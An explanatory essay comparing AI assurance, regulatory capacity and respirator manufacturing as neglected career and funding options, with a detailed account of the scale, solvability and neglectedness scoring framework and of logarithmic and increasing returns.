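# Choosing neglected work around AI: assurance, regulatory capacity and complementary industries

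## What AI-adjacent work is and who decides whether to do it

AI-adjacent work is work that affects how artificial intelligence turns out but doesn't involve building AI models or studying how they function. Some people who do it test AI systems on behalf of outsiders. Others enforce government rules for AI companies, and others make physical goods that AI needs or that become more useful as AI improves. This work is less well known than model building or technical safety research, which looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend.

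AI assurance, regulatory capacity and complementary industries are three areas of AI-adjacent work. An auditor, a civil servant and a factory manager have different training and employers, and the areas also differ in who pays for the work and who benefits from it. The only reason to group them is to compare them as options for a career or a budget.

### AI assurance

AI assurance means measuring, testing and certifying AI systems, and the controls around them, so that others can judge whether to trust them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy. An assessor gathers data on how a system performs, weighs the risks against an agreed benchmark, and reports the result to the people who need it, sometimes as a certificate. In a bias audit, for example, the assessor checks a system's inputs and decisions for unfair treatment. The field has no fixed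 definition yet, according to Lukasz Szpruch, a professor cited by the accountancy body ICAEW in *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025).

A company can do much of this for itself, but it then has an interest in passing its own product. This is why there is a role for third-party assessors, organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems they neither develop nor use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of what an assessor would need to know about those models is confidential.

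The organisation METR employs engineers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to its job advertisement, an engineer designs a test, such as a piece of AI research that a dangerous model could do unaided, and studies how human volunteers perform on it to check that the test measures what it should. The engineer then runs current models on the test, varying how they are prompted and equipped, because a model that fails under one set-up may succeed under another.

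### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that let a public body carry out its rules. A law can exist without it. On 4 February 2026 British regulators told a parliamentary committee that statutory powers alone would not deal with the harms of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none regulates only AI.

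Definitions of regulatory capacity vary. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading national policies, covers legal authority, resources and expertise, and coordination between agencies. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific about staff. *Article 70*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires each member state to give its AI authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The authorities must permanently have enough staff available with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, and the state must review its needs every year.

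A technical officer at a regulator does work similar to that of an engineer at METR. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission sought "Technology Specialists" for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act. They would build benchmarks, test general-purpose models for large-scale risks, and investigate possible breaches alongside lawyers and policy staff.

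The two jobs carry different powers. The AI Office can request documents, order a company to correct a problem, and fine it. A private assessor has only the access the developer agrees to give, usually under a one-off contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that this lets the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

### Complementary industries

A complementary industry is one whose output becomes more valuable as AI becomes cheaper or more capable. Electricity is the simplest case, since more use of AI means more demand for power. Protective equipment is a less obvious case, which becomes more valuable if AI creates new dangers. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defending against engineered pandemics, discusses the possibility that AI tools could redesign a pathogen so that screening misses it. Unlike a vaccine, which works against a particular organism,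 a respirator works against almost anything people might breathe in, including a pathogen no one has seen before.

The product is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars* estimates that a typical one costs less than $50, filters out at least 99% of incoming particles, and lasts more than ten years in storage. In a severe pandemic, the first people to need them would be the 12 to 45 million in the United States who run power plants, water systems and hospitals.

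A manager at a factory that makes such masks spends the day on ordinary industrial matters such as filter material, certification and how much spare capacity to keep. The hard part is handling a sudden surge in orders. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Standards and PPE Manufacturing Capacity* (2023), a speaker named Dente described suppliers of filter material, resins and packaging who plan from past sales and hesitate to hold stock that may not sell. A factory with idle machines can therefore still run out of filters.

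Complementary industries have the loosest tie to AI of the three areas. Masks, for example, would also be worth having in a natural pandemic, and how much AI adds to their value depends on how much it helps attackers, which is uncertain.

### Who pays and who benefits

The company being assessed often pays for assurance, and it gains a selling point and a chance to fix faults early. Customers, investors and insurers also benefit, because they can rely on the result without doing their own tests. Businesses that use AI are a large part of the potential demand. The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes firms that are not confident their own systems comply with the law. But an assessor who depends on the assessed company for income has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues want people to explore other ways of paying urgently.

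Taxpayers fund most regulators, and the public benefits, including people who never use the regulated products. Some regulators also charge the firms they oversee. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover a significant part of the cost of reviewing their drugs, according to Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila.

Hospitals, industrial employers and other customers buy protective equipment in normal years, but equipment meant for a catastrophe has no obvious buyer. Whoever buys it pays now for something that may never be needed, and most of the benefit would go to other people, since a mask on a power-station worker helps keep electricity running for a whole town.

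### Why these areas draw less attention

Part of the explanation is how people find problems to work on. *Want to do good?*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, observes that most people take up whichever social problem first catches their interest, and that they are most likely to come across the problems that already get the most attention. In AI, people come across the models, which have names, launch dates and a very large number of users, unlike an enforcement file or a warehouse of masks.

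Pay has the same effect, at least for regulators. Von Knebel describes public bodies with small budgets trying to recruit specialists whom private firms pay more, and then facing legal barriers to the information those specialists would need. Assurance providers told the UK government, for its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), that they struggle to find people who combine machine learning with law, governance and technical standards. The way into assurance is unclear because nobody has yet settled which combination of skills the job requires, so a student cannot simply train for it.

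Interest in protective equipment fades between emergencies. In *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the Federation of American Scientists reports that many American states have begun discarding masks they bought in 2020, as the stock expires and storage costs become harder to justify. As of 2022, the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks for some 50 million essential workers. At one mask per worker per day, that is a little under eleven days' supply.

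These accounts come mostly from people who want more money or staff for the area they describe. They are good evidence that the work is hard to see and hard to staff, but weaker evidence that all of it is neglected. In assurance, for example, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it.

### Who decides, and what each can move

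A person choosing a career controls little beyond their own working years, so 80,000 Hours frames the choice as a search for the problem where an extra year of work would do the most good. It adds that personal fit can outweigh the ranking of problems. Someone who would make a poor auditor but an excellent production engineer should weigh that heavily. Individuals are also limited to the jobs that exist. The European Commission expected about 40 openings in the AI Office during 2027, open only to EU citizens, on one-year contracts extendable to a total of six years. It reserved the right to cancel or postpone the openings if the budget fell short.

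Foundations and private donors can fund work that has no paying customer. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given out hundreds of millions of dollars for biosecurity alone by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed the head of its biosecurity programme. In assurance, Brundage and colleagues would like philanthropists to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, and for research that would make deeper audits possible.

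Large physical purchases can cost more than private donors can afford. *The Four Pillars* puts the cost of 30 million respirators for American critical workers at under $500 million, which a very large donor could conceivably cover. That is less than $17 a mask, but the plan lists current prices of $20 to $80. The estimate therefore depends on cheaper masks, and the plan mentions overseas manufacturers who claim to make them for under $5. At $50 each, 40 million masks would cost $2 billion, which would require government funding.

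Governments can also compel companies to act, which no donor can do. They can create a regulator and fund its posts, require a company to open its records, or refuse to buy AI systems that no outsider has audited. They can also shape a profession. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to write a code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and map the information they should receive from clients. These measures tend to be slow because they depend on budgets and legislation.

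The three kinds of decision-maker depend on one another. For example, a regulator can hire engineers only if a government funds the positions and enough good engineers apply.

### What one more person or dollar adds

All three face the question of how much difference a little more effort would make. Suppose four neighbours pick apples from the same tree for an hour each, one after another. The first takes the low branches and fills ten baskets. The second fills six, the third three, and the fourth, up a ladder, only one. This pattern, in which each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before, is called diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours also uses fruit picking to explain that the first people to work on a social problem find the easy opportunities, and later ones are left with harder ones. It allows that returns sometimes increase, especially inside an organisation, but treats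 diminishing returns as the norm.

The marginal return is the good done by one more person or dollar, given what is already being spent. The four neighbours averaged five baskets each, but that average is no guide for a fifth neighbour deciding whether to join, because the fourth hour brought in only one basket and a fifth hour would probably bring in less.

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person or grant makes compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose neighbours take turns picking apples, and the third picks three of the twenty baskets they collect. If she had stayed home, the fourth would have picked those apples instead, and the total would have been nineteen. Her counterfactual impact is therefore one basket, not three. If someone else had been waiting to take her place, it would have been zero.

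The same reasoning applies to a job at a regulator. A specialist who takes one of the AI Office posts may do excellent work, but if the next candidate was nearly as good, the specialist's counterfactual impact is only the difference between what the two would achieve. That impact is much larger if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. A donor's counterfactual impact depends on what a government or another foundation would have paid for anyway.

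People often misjudge a programme's effect by comparing participants before and after it. 80,000 Hours describes Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them out of crime. The visits probably caused crime, because similar young people who never took part improved more than those who did. The programme had seemed to work because participants committed fewer crimes afterwards than before.

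The third neighbour could have gone to a different tree. An hour at an equally full, untouched tree next door would have brought in ten baskets instead of one, a gain of nine. This is the basic argument for neglected work, and it depends on the second tree having as much fruit within reach as the first one did. Career advisers and funders therefore consider a problem's scale and solvability as well as how neglected it is.

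## The formula for scale, solvability and neglectedness

### From three questions to a formula

The comparison began as three questions with no numbers attached. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was working on its research project GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell had started by looking for the best charities, and the new project then looked for the best individual projects to fund. This was hard in unfamiliar fields, where staff quickly changed their opinion of a proposal as they learned more and needed to know who else was funding similar work. GiveWell (2013) therefore decided to compare whole causes. It defined a cause roughly as a set of problems where the people working on them are likely to deal with one another and the people evaluating them need overlapping knowledge.

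For each cause, GiveWell's staff planned to ask what the problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it. They wanted causes that attracted unusually little philanthropic money for how important and tractable (solvable) they were. A short first investigation took about 20 hours. Karnofsky (2014), in *GiveWell Labs*, counted 19 of these by the following March, along with two longer ones. The staff relied on judgement, without multiplying the factors together, and GiveWell aimed to explain those judgements openly.

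Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed the algebra to answer a different question: how much money research deserves when nobody can tell how hard the problem is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) compares spending one more dollar on research today with saving it for a year. If people have already spent z dollars on the problem, the extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If a solution this year is worth B more than a solution next year, the dollar buys an expected benefit of kB/z.

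In this expression, B measures the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness, and k its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's three factors, and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. The evidence is modest, because the assumption of diminishing returns already included the division by z.

For a problem that other people also fund, the estimated benefit of an extra dollar becomes pB/(R ln(y/z)), where R is current annual spending, B is the annual benefit of a solution, and p is the chance of finding one by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra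 dollar brings an expected benefit of about $22.

If fusion might instead need 1,000 times as much spending, the logarithm rises only to 6.9 and the benefit falls to about $14. This is why Cotton-Barratt thought tractability might matter less than scale and neglectedness, as long as a solution is plausible. For a perpetual motion machine, p is almost zero, so the return is almost zero too.

80,000 Hours turned these ideas into a scoring system for people choosing careers, renaming importance, tractability and uncrowdedness as scale, solvability and neglectedness. *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, dates this version to an April 2016 article by Robert Wiblin and credits the definitions to Cotton-Barratt. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours scored ten areas that year and rated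 risks from AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which scored lowest. 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until a rewrite in February 2017 gave it its present definition, the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve (80,000 Hours, 2017).

### The three ratios

What a donor or job-seeker wants to know is the marginal return. It is hard to estimate in one step, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three ratios:

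- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentage of the problem solved, which is at the bottom of scale and the top of solvability. It also cancels the percentage increase in resources, which is at the bottom of solvability and the top of neglectedness. This leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal return.

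Suppose people lose one million years of healthy life to a disease each year, and charities spend $10 million a year fighting it. A donor who gives another $100,000 increases spending by 1%. If doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, a 1% increase should solve about 0.1% of it, which is 1,000 years of healthy life. Each year of healthy life therefore costs the donor $100.

The step from a doubling to a 1% increase is a simplification. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that every doubling solves the same amount. In that case, the first 1% would solve about 0.14% of the problem. The error is the same for every problem, so it does not affect comparisons between problems.

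Solvability is usually the hardest ratio to estimate, because it is a forecast. 80,000 Hours looks for rigorously tested programmes, untested ideas that someone could try cheaply, and a good record in related fields. When a problem needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally that of several experts. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

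The formula is unnecessary where good data exist. 80,000 Hours recommends comparing two health programmes, for example, directly by what each achieved per dollar. The three ratios are for cases such as political advocacy and original research, where circumstances keep changing or nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Much of the work on AI regulation and assurance is like this.

### Scores that add

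80,000 Hours puts global spending on health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of more than 3,000. Because the quantities vary so widely, it scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten and one point means a factor of about 3.2. It adds the scores instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

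On the crowdedness scale, a high score means an uncrowded problem. A problem that gets $100,000 a year or less scores 12, and each tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by 2, down to 0 at $100 billion. For amounts in between, the score is 22 minus twice the base-ten logarithm of annual spending, so $30 million scores about 7. A parallel column scores full-time staff in the same steps, from 12 for one person to 0 for a million. Another scores active supporters, from 12 for a thousand or fewer to 0 for a billion. 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high scores, because even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them. Unless its staff have searched thoroughly, they assume that a problem gets at least $1 million a year, which caps the score at 10.

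A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort on it would solve all of it, 6 if that would solve 10%, 4 for 1%, 2 for 0.1% and 0 for 0.01%.

Scale is scored from 0 to 16 using several measures. A problem scores 10 if solving it would save 10 million years of healthy life a year, raise world output by $1 trillion a year, or cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01%. If solving it would do more than one of these, only the largest effect counts. Treating these measures as equivalent is as much a moral judgement as a measurement, and 80,000 Hours admits that its choice of them no longer fully matches its thinking. In AI-adjacent work, a bias audit protects people from unfair treatment and a respirator protects them in a catastrophe, so ranking the two would depend heavily on how much weight the ranker gives each kind of benefit.

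### A worked example

In an invented example, well testing gets $10 million a year, which scores 8 for neglectedness, and clinic building gets $1 billion, which scores 4. Solving either problem would save 10 million years of healthy life a year, so both score 10 for scale. In the first case, doubling the money spent on either problem would solve 1% of it. In the second, clinics are ten times more solvable, so doubling their money would solve 10% of the problem.

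| Area | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Total | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well testing | 10 | 4 | 8 | 22 | $100 |
| Clinics, equally solvable | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | $10,000 |
| Clinics, ten times more solvable | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | $1,000 |

If both are equally solvable, well testing scores four points higher than clinics, a factor of 100. Doubling the well-testing budget costs $10 million and saves 100,000 healthy years, while saving the same number through clinics costs $1 billion. If clinics were ten times more solvable, the gap would shrink to two points and well testing would still be ten times better. Clinics would need a solvability score of 8 to match well testing, meaning that a second billion dollars would solve the entire problem.

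80,000 Hours also converts a problem's total score into the number of healthy years one extra worker would save each year. A total of 20 corresponds to 100 healthy years, and a total of 24 to 10,000. These figures agree with the table if a worker costs $100,000 a year. 80,000 Hours considers the absolute figures extremely approximate, advises against relying on them, and uses the scores only to compare problems.

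### Direct and indirect effort

Companies and researchers often help with a problem while trying to do something else. Few institutes set out to prevent the causes of ageing, but much ordinary biomedical research answers related questions, and 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from it. This indirect effort is hard to measure. 80,000 Hours tried to include it in neglectedness but found that impractical, and since the 2017 rewrite it has counted only direct effort, meaning work aimed deliberately at the problem.

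A lower solvability score corrects for indirect work. If most of the useful work on a problem is indirect, people have probably tried many of the promising ideas already, so doubling the small amount of direct work will achieve less.

Suppose a problem gets $1 million a year of direct effort and $99 million of equally useful indirect effort, and that doubling the full $100 million would solve 10% of it. Counting all the effort gives a score of 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability. Counting only the direct $1 million raises neglectedness to 10. But doubling that $1 million increases total effort by only 1%, which solves about 0.1% of the problem, so solvability falls to 2. The two scores add up to 12 either way. Scoring neglectedness on direct effort but solvability on all effort wrongly gives 16, which makes the problem look a hundred times as promising as it is.

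This mistake is easy to make with AI-adjacent work. A factory that sells respirators to paint shops has machines and suppliers that would be valuable in a pandemic, even though it isn't preparing for one. A company that tests its own AI product to avoid a lawsuit may find the same fault an outside assessor would have found. Leaving both out of the neglectedness score is reasonable, as long as the solvability score is lower as a result.

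Neglectedness is also hard to score because some problems will attract much more money than others in the next few years. 80,000 Hours has no general solution, but suggests considering the trend in spending as well as its current level. It also treats this difficulty as a reason not to give any area an extremely low neglectedness score.

### Where the problem begins and ends

Scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem, so an estimate that describes the benefits broadly should not count the workers narrowly. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an informal guide to mistakes in such back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives the example of improving decision-making in important institutions. The benefits would be huge, and the area looks extremely neglected if the estimate counts only the few people who describe this as their job. A consistent estimate would also include the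 many other people who help institutions make sensible decisions.

Anyone who scores AI assurance is also tempted to define the problem broadly when estimating its scale and narrowly when counting the resources devoted to it. If the scale is all the harm AI systems might do, the resources have to include developers' own safety staff, regulators and everyone else who reduces that harm. The scale can include only the harm that outside assessment could prevent if third-party assessors are the only resources counted. Lizka recommends starting with the kind of work whose resources are being counted and defining the problem to fit it.

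It is also a mistake to score an approach as if it were a problem. Vaccination, for example, is an approach to the problem of disease. An approach may be able to solve only a small part of a problem, however much money it gets. No number of respirators would stop a pathogen that spread through food. Assurance, regulatory capacity and complementary industries are all approaches.

In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours explains that it removed institutional decision-making and two other "meta" problems from the list because it had always found them difficult to rank against the problems they are supposed to help with. It still considers them very important. Regulatory capacity and assurance are difficult to rank for a similar reason, since the value of a good regulator or assessor comes from the many separate harms it helps to prevent.

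Even with consistent boundaries, the choice of problem affects the score. Combating malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. Suppose a group of diseases takes away 10 million years of healthy life each year, charities spend $100 million on it, and doubling the money would solve 1% of the problem. The group scores 10 for scale, 4 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, a total of 20. One disease in the group causes a tenth of the harm but gets only a hundredth of the money. If it is equally solvable, it scores 8, 4 and 10, and its total of 22 makes it look ten times as pressing as the group.

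Narrowing the definition raises the score only if it picks out a part that receives less money relative to its harm. A disease with a tenth of the group's harm and a tenth of its money would total 20, the same as the group. A donor who can fund a neglected part has learned something useful by finding it. But comparing a disease chosen this way with a whole field such as education is misleading, because education has neglected parts too. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

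A person can also raise a score by broadening the definition of the problem. Lizka imagines a project to vaccinate 100 people, then someone adding 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. Scale rises about a thousandfold, or six points. Neglectedness hardly changes, because almost nobody is working in the war zone. Solvability should fall drastically, but a common rule of thumb holds that most problems differ in solvability by a factor of no more than 100, so a hasty estimator subtracts at most four points. The project gains at least two points even though the money still goes to the same 100 people. Someone could broaden "good regulation of AI" in the same way, by including countries whose governments nobody in the field can influence.

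### Money, staff and personal fit

Money and staff can point to different neglectedness scores. 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, which belongs to the more crowded column, because that is where most of the resources are. An area with $1 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff scores 4 for money and 6 for staff, so it gets a 4. (80,000 Hours illustrates the rule with $10 billion and 1,000 staff and arrives at 4, but on its own table $10 billion scores 2.)

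The two columns agree when each worker accounts for $100,000 a year. In a complementary industry, a small workforce may run expensive machines, so a count of workers alone would make the industry look more neglected than it is. In an area that relies on volunteers, the budget alone can understate how much work is being done.

80,000 Hours leaves a fourth factor, personal fit, out of its published assessments of problems, but readers can add it themselves. Someone who has no relevant skills or could not be motivated to do the work scores 0, a reasonable fit scores 2, and someone who could become a world leader in the field scores 4. The two-point difference between a reasonable fit and a potential world leader means the latter counts for ten times as much. 80,000 Hours observes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

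Personal fit can cancel a two-point lead. When clinics were ten times more solvable, testing wells still led by 22 to 20. Someone who would be a reasonable well tester and an exceptional clinic builder adds 2 points for wells and 4 for clinics, which brings both totals to 24. Fit matters most for people who hope to contribute as researchers or entrepreneurs, and less for those who plan to earn money and donate it. 80,000 Hours also warns that people tend to underestimate how interested they could become in an unfamiliar problem, so a low fit score may partly reflect what they are used to.

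### How much confidence the scores deserve

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. Four points represent a factor of 100, so even an apparent thirtyfold advantage is only weak evidence that one problem is better than another. In the table above, well testing leads the more solvable clinics by much less than four points.

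Large gaps also need discounting. By these scores, some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the gap is that large. A very high score may be a mistake that nobody has noticed, and work that seems unimportant now may turn out to be unexpectedly useful. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* says that extra work on the top problems may be worth only 100 to 1,000 times as much as extra work on more familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

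That list is ranked but has no numerical scores, and 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. The list draws partly on regular surveys of specialists and general advisers who share 80,000 Hours' values, according to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Their agreement is weaker evidence about scale than agreement among people with different values would be.

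Lizka trusts these calculations most for quick comparisons between narrow, well-defined problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Auditing AI models, staffing a regulator and manufacturing respirators have much less in common than two diseases do. For such comparisons, Lizka suggests checking the result in another way, such as estimating directly what a particular project would cost and achieve.

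## When neglect signals a high return and when it does not

Under 80,000 Hours' scoring, if a field's resources grow tenfold and its solvability stays the same, an extra dollar achieves a tenth as much. Diminishing returns alone don't imply a drop of that size. The case for this rate comes largely from Cotton-Barratt, who wrote two essays about whole fields after the one on problems of unknown difficulty.

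### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt proposes that in an area with many different problems, the benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of resources then adds roughly the same benefit, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The area could be a research field, a set of related policies that lobbyists want, or a series of improvements to an industry's products. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

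For this argument, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of the problems in a field range fairly smoothly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single solution is worth far more than all the others. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable. If people start with the easiest, they spend $1 million on the first ten, $10 million on the next ten and $100 million on the last ten. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before but does the same amount of good.

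Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know everything and always choose the problem with the most benefit per dollar, and people who know nothing and divide their effort equally among all the problems. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases, but they fall more slowly when people know nothing. In a spreadsheet model where the problems are equally valuable and each is 5% harder than the last, the logarithmic rule implies that the return on an extra unit of effort should halve as total effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. With equal division, it fell by a factor of only about 1.4 when there were 100 problems and 1.9 when there were 200. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the discrepancy is mostly an artefact, because the model runs out of problems while most real fields find new questions as they grow.

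The rule is meant for problems that people need to solve only once. Cotton-Barratt contrasts these with proofreading a book or giving every child a laptop, where people repeat a known task and can estimate the resources needed fairly well. Writing the first good test for a dangerous AI ability is a one-off problem, whereas making respirators is a repeated task, and the second million need not be harder to make than the first.

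### What the evidence covers

Nicholas Rescher had reached the same rule from the opposite direction in *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher started from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources behind them grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. If a field's resources double every ten years and each doubling brings the same number of discoveries, then so does each decade.

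New drug approvals in the United States also fit the pattern, since they have been roughly linear over time despite exponentially growing spending. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, drug companies may face obstacles other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

The third piece of evidence is the experience curve. Each time manufacturers double their production of something, its unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. Logarithmic returns would explain this if manufacturers learn in proportion to how much they make and if improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. But whether returns seem to diminish depends on how output is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes far more researchers than it did in the 1970s, which looks like diminishing returns. However, each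 doubling now adds so many more transistors that the number added per researcher has risen. A curve measured in percentages can therefore mislead someone who cares about the total number of lives saved or accidents prevented.

Returns in a field as new as AI assurance may diminish more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. Applying this finding to returns assumes that counting contributors is a reliable way to measure progress, which Cotton-Barratt doubts when reporting it.

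All of this evidence covers what happens within one field as it grows. It is much less useful for judging whether a small field is a better choice than a large one, because doubling resources may be worth far more in one field than in another.

### How much further a dollar goes in a small field

In symbols, the benefit is B = k ln R + c, where R is the total spent on the field so far, ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how productive the field is, and c is a constant. Doubling R adds about 0.69k to B. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, k/R.

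Suppose one field has received $10 million, another has received $1 billion, and k is the same for both. A donor has $1 million to give. In the smaller field, the donation raises the total by 10%, and the benefit is k × ln(1.1), or about 0.0953k. In the larger field, it raises the total by 0.1%, and the benefit is k × ln(1.001), or about 0.0010k. The donation achieves about 95 times as much in the smaller field. The figure is a little under 100 because the donation is large enough to use up some of the easy opportunities. The larger field would be the better choice only if its k were more than about 95 times the smaller field's.

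In an established field, researchers can estimate k from past progress. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research whose funding grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase buys about 0.6 months of healthy life, so a doubling would buy about 14 months. In a new field, k is a guess because there is no such record.

The 95-fold advantage also depends on the shape of the curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a mathematical post on the EA Forum, reports that Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default but in 2021 used a gentler curve for GiveWell, on which the marginal return falls in proportion to R to the power 0.375. The same donation gives very different results on different curves, even if both fields are equally productive:

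| How the marginal return falls as R grows | Advantage of the $10 million field |
|---|---|
| In proportion to R (logarithmic returns) | 95 times |
| In proportion to the square root of R | 10 times |
| In proportion to R to the power 0.375 | 5.5 times |
| Not at all (constant returns) | None |

According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the shape of the returns curve depends on how many mediocre projects there are for each excellent one. If returns are logarithmic, a funder who halves the minimum standard for projects finds twice as much to fund. On Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell, the same funder finds more than six times as much, so a growing budget lowers the standard only slowly.

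Annual budgets can also be a poor guide to R. If a field's spending has long grown by 5% a year, the total so far is about 21 times this year's budget. At 50% a year, the total is only three times this year's budget. Two fields that each spend $10 million this year could therefore have received $210 million and $30 million in total, and an extra dollar would achieve seven times as much in the faster-growing one if k were equal. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* lists past spending among the things estimators forget. Earlier workers may already have tried and abandoned an approach that looks untouched.

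### When the first dollars achieve little

Taken literally, k/R gives an infinite return on the first dollar in a field that nobody has worked on. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning and end of a field. At the beginning, it can be wrong in either direction, because there may be easy discoveries to make or a lot to build before anyone can discover anything.

*A cause can be too neglected*, an EA Forum post by Saulius, explains why neglect may not signal a high return. Saulius had been looking into the treatment of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on these issues. But someone starting this work has to gather the basic knowledge from scratch, run an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. A new suicide hotline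 has few of these difficulties, because experienced people can teach the staff and donors already understand the purpose.

Set-up costs create increasing returns, where each further unit of resources achieves more than the last. In the discussion under *A cause can be too neglected*, Pablo Stafforini quotes the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who thinks many projects go through such a phase as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale.

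Suppose an organisation that tests AI systems needs $3 million for staff, methods and legal agreements before it can assess anything. A donor who gives it $1 million buys no assessments. Three donors who each give $1 million to a different new organisation also buy none, though their combined money could have started one. One commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* therefore suggests calculating neglectedness for the amount a donor can invest instead of for a single extra dollar.

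Saulius calls set-up costs a minor argument against new causes, since the first people to try one may learn enough to justify the expense. Some costs are also lower for people with experience in a related field. Animal campaigners already know how to lobby legislators, for example, though Saulius doubts that their campaigns against large companies would work on bait sellers. AI assessors can likewise borrow methods from accountancy, though not for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities.

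Businesses in a competitive market rarely leave increasing returns unused for long. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can borrow money, expand and undercut its rivals until the savings run out. A research institute in the same position has to convince donors that its next project will be cheaper than its last, and few donors examine this closely. Donor-funded assurance organisations are therefore more likely than mask manufacturers to stall while growth would still lower their costs, because a manufacturer that expects a profit can expand without donors.

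Increasing returns can't continue indefinitely. If somebody could save lives for $100 each at any scale, $1 trillion would save ten billion people, more than are alive. Good opportunities eventually run out, so it is sensible to assume diminishing returns in large fields, even if many small ones haven't reached that stage.

### Thresholds

Some work produces its benefit only when it is finished. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, calls cases such as eliminating a disease or developing a vaccine "clustered value problems". If a vaccine takes 1,000 worker-years to develop, the last worker-year completes it but is no more necessary than the other 999. The essay argues that people should credit each worker-year with an equal share of the benefit, which would make joining early or late equally valuable.

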